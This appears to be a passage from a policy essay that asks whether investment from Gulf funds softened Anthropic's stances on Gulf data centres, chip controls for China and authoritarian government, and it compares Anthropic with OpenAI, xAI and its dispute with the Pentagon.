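The last reply is that nearly everyone accepts Gulf capital. Mubadala has 44 per cent of its portfolio in the United States (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Mubadala commits 44% of portfolio to US interests*). In October 2026 the American investment firm Apollo bought a minority stake in Mubadala's asset management business (The National, 2026, *Apollo takes minority stake in Abu Dhabi’s Mubadala Capital*). New York University has a campus in Abu Dhabi, and Georgetown has one in Qatar. In 2020 the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, itself an Anthropic investor, joined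 a group that bought a share in the rights to use Abu Dhabi's gas pipelines.

All these institutions profit from the arrangement, so their agreement is weak evidence that it is right. Their agreement does show that an objection to Gulf capital as such would be unfair if aimed only at Anthropic. But Anthropic, unlike Apollo, has told Washington that democracies must keep authoritarian governments from getting ahead in AI, and it sells a tool that could read a country's private messages.

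## What Anthropic has said and done since

If Gulf money changed Anthropic's behaviour, there should be some sign of it in the company's later record. Anthropic might have asked Washington for weaker policies, dropped a warning it used to give, or begun to run its models in the Gulf. Its public submissions did not name the Gulf states before the memo, so leaving them unnamed afterwards would not be a change.

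The hope of Gulf investment could have affected Anthropic from July 2025, when Amodei sent staff his memo. QIA became a shareholder that September, and MGX co-led a funding round in February 2026. The table compares Anthropic's public positions before and after the memo.

| Subject | Before the memo | After the memo | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for China | January to April 2025: strict controls, a ban on the H20 and support for the Diffusion Rule | January 2026: sales are like arming North Korea. May: close the loopholes for smuggling and remote access. June: support for two bills | Firmer |
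| Gulf data centres | March 2025: some authoritarian regimes are courting American AI companies. April: agreements between governments for sites with more than 50,000 chips | January 2026: "caution" about very large sites. May: promote exports of American AI, with no cap for friendly countries | Softer and vaguer |
| Authoritarian government in general | October 2024: share AI with countries that help to promote democracy | January 2026: autocracy may become unacceptable. June: share AI with countries that reject AI-powered repression | Mixed |

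### Chips for China

Anthropic's opposition to selling chips to China hardened as the government moved to allow more sales. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20 that Anthropic had asked the government to ban. At Davos the next month, Amodei compared such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, in remarks that TBPN Digest (2026) dates to 20 January. He repeated the comparison in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of AI published the same month, this time with the seller bragging that Boeing made the missile casings.

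Nvidia was funding Anthropic by then, having agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion. That is probably more than MGX has paid for all its Anthropic shares. Amodei's attack on Nvidia's China sales is the best evidence that Anthropic will publicly oppose the interests of a company that funds it. But his view was well known when Nvidia agreed to invest, and people would have noticed if he had dropped it. Anthropic had no equally well-known position on the Gulf.

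On 12 February 2026, the day it announced its Series G with MGX as a co-lead, Anthropic also announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a political group whose aims include export controls on AI chips. Later that month, Amodei said that cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) had cost Anthropic several hundred million dollars in revenue. The figure is the company's own, but Anthropic did ban Chinese-owned customers and must have lost some revenue as a result.

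The company's evidence for chip controls also improved. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper of 14 May, cited an estimate that Huawei would produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. It replaced the earlier smuggling examples of the lobsters and the pregnancy bump with a federal case in which prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. At $23,500 for an H100, that sum would buy up to 106,000 chips, about six times as many as in the Singapore case that Anthropic had cited in 2025.

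The paper also cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. American export law covers the sale of a chip but not its remote use, so the companies could do this legally. Legal rental of chips was already the better argument for limits on third countries in 2025, and Anthropic could now name companies doing it.

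In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei called two bills in Congress a good first step. The MATCH Act would press allied countries to adopt American controls on chipmaking equipment. The OVERWATCH Act would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China and other adversaries.

Anthropic did not give up its China policy for Gulf money, but this is weak evidence about the influence of Gulf investors, because they have no obvious reason to mind when China gets fewer chips. The request most likely to affect them concerns remote access. A rule against renting restricted chips to Chinese companies would apply to G42 as much as to a data centre in Malaysia, though G42 says it already screens such customers.

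### Data centres in the Gulf

Four months after the memo, Washington approved large chip sales to two Gulf companies. The Commerce Department authorised G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. At about 3 kilowatts a chip, including cooling and networking, 35,000 chips would need roughly

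35,000 × 3 kW = 105,000 kW,

or a tenth of a gigawatt. G42's first planned cluster in Abu Dhabi is ten times that size. Each approval also fell short of the 50,000 chips at which Anthropic had wanted an agreement between governments, although a GB300 is much faster than the chips in use when it proposed that number.

Amodei discussed data centres of this kind two months later in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He listed, in order of severity, the actors he feared might use AI to seize or entrench power. The CCP came first, followed by democracies with competitive AI industries, "non-democratic countries with large datacenters", and AI companies themselves.

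He gave two reasons for ranking such countries below China. Most have no company that builds frontier models, so they could run advanced AI on a large scale but not advance it. Most are also less repressive than China. Freedom House rates both the UAE and Qatar as freer than China, though the UAE's score is not far above China's. He accepted that these governments could seize the data centres and use the AI inside them, and called this "a risk to keep in mind".

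In a footnote he added that there were arguments for building large data centres in such countries, particularly if companies from democracies controlled them, because the centres could help democracies compete with China. He saw little risk in smaller sites but advised caution about very large ones where the rule of law was weaker.

This is milder than Anthropic's position in April 2025, when the company wanted host governments to sign binding agreements. Amodei recommended caution without saying who should exercise it or how. The only danger he mentioned was seizure, and he left out American dependence on foreign data centres, which Anthropic had stressed in April.

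He gave no figure for "very large" either. The full five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi must qualify, but it is unclear whether its first gigawatt does.

The May paper went further in the same direction. Anthropic asked the Trump administration to keep promoting "trusted AI hardware and models" around the world, so that Chinese suppliers would not get a foothold. A year earlier it had defended the Diffusion Rule, which capped such exports. Its May recommendations included neither a cap nor agreements between governments. Anthropic did ask Washington to stop Chinese companies from using foreign data centres, which was one purpose of the agreements, but it left out the conditions on the host government.

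These changes are the clearest softening of Anthropic's position in the record, and they concern the subject on which the Gulf states have the most at stake. They came after the US government had abandoned the rule that Anthropic had earlier asked it to amend.

### Authoritarian governments in general

Amodei criticised authoritarian rule more harshly than before in *The Adolescence of Technology*, though he was more accommodating in his next essay. He argued that some uses of powerful AI, such as large-scale surveillance and mass propaganda, should perhaps count as crimes against humanity. He also raised the possibility that people could no longer accept autocracy as a form of government, much as feudalism became unworkable after industrialisation. He presented this as a stronger version of his position but did not adopt it. Even so, he published the essay a few weeks before MGX, which answers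 to a hereditary ruler, co-led a funding round.

thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, judged the essay "entirely consistent" with Amodei's earlier statements. That is fair for the essay's main argument about China and repression, but less so for the footnote on data centres.

The June essay relaxed the terms for other countries to join the democracies. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei had wanted to share AI with countries that supported a coalition's efforts to promote democracy. In June he asked members to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those he proposed for the United States, including a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons. The coalition would start with democracies and then welcome "countries that are less naturally aligned" if they met its standards. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs.

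A hereditary ruler could meet these conditions without holding an election. The 2024 essay left it unclear whether friendly monarchies could belong, but under the new one they can if they change how they use AI. The UAE would have trouble qualifying, given the reports about ToTok and G42.

Amodei did not make clear what would happen to a friendly monarchy that did not qualify for the coalition. In one sentence he proposed denying the AI supply chain to everyone outside it, and in another he proposed denying chips to "adversaries". Under the first proposal, which is far stricter than current American policy, Abu Dhabi would have to give up AI surveillance or lose its American chips, while under the second it could keep both.

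The new membership rule would suit Gulf investors better than the old one. Amodei may instead have changed the rule because he concluded that too few countries would join a coalition to promote democracy. No public evidence shows which reason he had.

Anthropic names no Gulf state in the May paper. The Intercept criticised the company for writing about authoritarian governments without mentioning Abu Dhabi's stake. That criticism is partly unfair, because Anthropic explains that it concentrates on the CCP as the regime "most able to use frontier AI to cement authoritarianism". China is also the only country besides the United States with well-funded laboratories near the frontier.

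The criticism is stronger where the paper generalises, because Anthropic writes as if "democracies" and "the US and its allies" were the same group, opposed to "authoritarian regimes". This doesn't account for an autocracy that hosts American forces, buys American chips and owns shares in American AI companies.

The paper also says American laboratories have a "colossal capital advantage from revenues and financing" over Chinese ones. Some of that financing came from Abu Dhabi and Doha. Amodei privately told his staff something close to the argument that Gulf capital helps democracies stay ahead. The paper leaves that argument out, although it would have been most relevant there.

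### Where Anthropic runs its models

Amodei told staff that Anthropic would not build data centres in the Gulf, and there is no report that it has. The sites reported for its largest dedicated projects are in the United States. In November 2025 Anthropic announced $50 billion of data centres with the cloud company Fluidstack, starting in Texas and New York. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a debt deal of about $36 billion to buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic, reportedly for sites in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana.

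Augment also reports that Anthropic's agreement with Amazon covers up to five gigawatts, the amount Anthropic once projected for training a frontier model. The company has therefore kept its promise without running short of places to train its models, and doing so probably hurt it less than Amodei feared when he wrote about rivals gaining an advantage.

Cloud contracts make the record harder to check. According to *Wall Street Journal* figures quoted by thezvi, Anthropic has committed $111 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon, $31 billion to Microsoft, and up to $86 billion to the smaller providers Nscale and Lambda, for a total of up to $338 billion. The figures don't show where each supplier's machines will be.

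Microsoft matters most here because it has its own AI chips in the UAE. Its president, Brad Smith, wrote in November 2025 that the company was using them to give customers access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. This could mean that Claude runs on chips in the UAE, or that Microsoft's systems there pass requests to a data centre in another country.

If Claude runs in the UAE, then a copy of its weights is in a country that Anthropic would call authoritarian. Anthropic would not have built anything there, so Amodei would have kept his promise as he worded it. But the risk of theft that Anthropic described in 2025 depends on where the weights are and who guards them, and hardly at all on who owns the building. Microsoft may guard them well. Anthropic could settle the matter by publishing a list of the countries where its partners are allowed to store its weights.

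The prospectus treats export controls mainly as a business risk. Zhou (2026) reports in *The China Clause* that Anthropic warned that Washington might stop it from serving customers linked to China and that Beijing might limit access to American models. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* adds that trade restrictions could interrupt Anthropic's supply of chips, most of which come from Taiwan.

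Anthropic had experienced such controls itself by then. After the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, the company switched both models off for all customers, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Anthropic also sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against the order. Someone can consistently support controls on chips for China and oppose an order that cut off users in allied democracies. The order may have made Anthropic warier of export controls in general, but its prospectus does not show whether it did, since a company must list regulations that could hurt it even if it supports them.

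### OpenAI and xAI

MGX has also backed OpenAI and xAI, and both have chosen to build in the Gulf. In July 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used language much like Anthropic's when he wrote in the *Washington Post* that the world faced a choice between a democratic vision of AI and an authoritarian one. MGX invested in OpenAI that October, and seven months later OpenAI announced its campus in Abu Dhabi. In November 2025, xAI announced a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia with Humain, which Semafor lists among xAI's recent backers.

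Anthropic has gone more than seven months without a similar announcement. By late November 2026, nine months had passed since MGX co-led the Series G, and more than a year since QIA first invested. Three companies are too few to prove much, and OpenAI and xAI had their own commercial reasons to build in the region. But their choices make Anthropic's restraint more informative, because a frontier developer with the same shareholder and a similar need for computing could easily have agreed to build there too.

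OpenAI's example also shows that using the language of democracy commits a company to little. Altman signed an agreement with Abu Dhabi less than a year after publishing his article. Anthropic's refusal to build there is therefore better evidence of its views than anything in the May paper.

### Why Anthropic says little about the Gulf

One explanation for Anthropic's reticence is that it has always cared mainly about China. Much of Amodei's interview with ChinaTalk after DeepSeek released its R1 model was about China, as were the company's 2025 submissions. A company with that priority would use examples from Southeast Asia, where it had reports of Chinese companies training models, and would have less to say about Abu Dhabi. This accounts well for why Anthropic named no Gulf state before or after the investment, but less well for the missing agreements between governments, because Anthropic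 had proposed them largely to keep chips and computing away from China.

The Trump administration's withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule may explain that omission, since Anthropic then had little reason to keep proposing amendments to the rule. But Anthropic did not treat the president's decision on the H200 as final, and Amodei publicly attacked that decision. One difference is that Congress was considering bills on sales to China, which Anthropic could support.

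Criticising the Gulf deals would also have hurt Anthropic politically. David Sacks, who had defended the deals, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to shape regulation in its own favour. By the following spring, Anthropic was in open conflict with the administration. It had good reasons to avoid another quarrel, regardless of who its shareholders were.

Anthropic's position on Gulf data centres became milder as it sought and received the Gulf funds' money, while its position on China, which matters less to the funds, became firmer. Investor influence could roughly explain this pattern, but so could Anthropic adapting to Washington. The harsh passage on autocracy also fits poorly with a company trying to please monarchs.

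Embarrassment seems the most likely reason that the May paper does not mention Anthropic's Gulf shareholders. American policy and a focus on China do not explain the omission well. Investor influence seems less likely, because MGX advertises the connection and would presumably be glad if Anthropic did too. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that failing to take a position on political or social issues could hurt it, so it knows that silence carries risks.

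A focus on China probably explains most of Anthropic's reticence, and the change in American policy probably explains most of the softening since 2025. The investors may also have had some influence, but public documents cannot show how much. An internal draft or a former employee's account could change this assessment more than another policy paper would.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic has refused an open demand from a powerful customer, the US Defense Department. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the department then labeled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the label in court. In June, Fortune (2026) quoted a post by Pete Hegseth,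 the head of the department, saying that it had kicked Anthropic out of its building "forever".

Government contracts bring in less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Warns US Government Actions Could Hurt Customer Ties Ahead Of IPO*. At the pace of the first nine months of 2026, that is under $440 million a year. The earlier estimate for replacing one Series G backer was a one-time cost of about $600 million, so the direct revenue Anthropic gave up is of the same order as what losing a Gulf fund might have cost it. Anthropic also took on a larger risk, because the label could drive away commercial customers who work with the government. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) lists the Pentagon among the dangers the company described to investors.

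Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's demand is good evidence that the company can do what Amodei promised in the memo and "hold firm if they ask". It is only partial evidence about how Anthropic would respond to investors, because the Pentagon made its demand openly. Anthropic could refuse in public, and customers and staff admired it for doing so. The Intercept called the quarrel a "killer marketing advantage". A Gulf fund that wanted something would probably ask in private, and a quiet refusal would win Anthropic no such admiration. The dispute also isn't evidence about whether Anthropic would censor itself without being asked.

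The timing also helped Anthropic refuse, because it had closed a $30 billion funding round about two weeks before the president's order. Refusing would have been harder in July 2025, when the company was losing about $350 million a month and Amodei was worried about what Gulf investors might ask for.

### The critics' conclusion and the best reply

Matthew Tokson, the law professor who suspects Anthropic of cynicism, told The Intercept that the UAE is, like China, "at the forefront of AI-based authoritarian surveillance". He argues that a company sincerely opposed to AI surveillance would object to both countries, but Anthropic campaigns against China while selling shares to the UAE. He therefore thinks its talk of democracy is meant to keep regulation light.

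Anthropic's later record counts against the idea that it was using China to avoid regulation. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that frontier AI now needed binding regulation, modelled on how the government regulates aircraft. Under his proposal, outside experts would have to test the most powerful models, and the government could block a release it judged too dangerous. Anthropic had also supported state laws that require AI developers to disclose their safety procedures.

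Tokson could answer that rules for the whole industry would hurt Anthropic less than acting alone, and may hurt smaller rivals more. Anthropic's conduct gives this some support. In September 2026, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, but thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators whether or not others do, and will slow down only if others do. This resembles Amodei's reasoning about Gulf money. It could be sincere, but it also lets Anthropic avoid the largest sacrifices.

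The best reply to the comparison is that China could do more with AI than the UAE could. China has laboratories close to the frontier, a very large military and an industry that is trying to replace American chips. The UAE has repressive security services but no frontier developer. Someone who fears that an authoritarian state will use AI to dominate the world can reasonably spend nearly all their effort on China, even if they think Emirati surveillance is just as wrong as China's.

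This reply is strongest for Qatar, which has neither an AI industry like Abu Dhabi's nor a comparable record of AI surveillance. For the UAE, it depends on a gap in computing power that American export licences are starting to close. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's test was access to AI combined with political power and a history of repression. As G42's campus adds chips, the UAE will meet that test more fully, and Anthropic will find it harder to justify treating the country as a minor concern.
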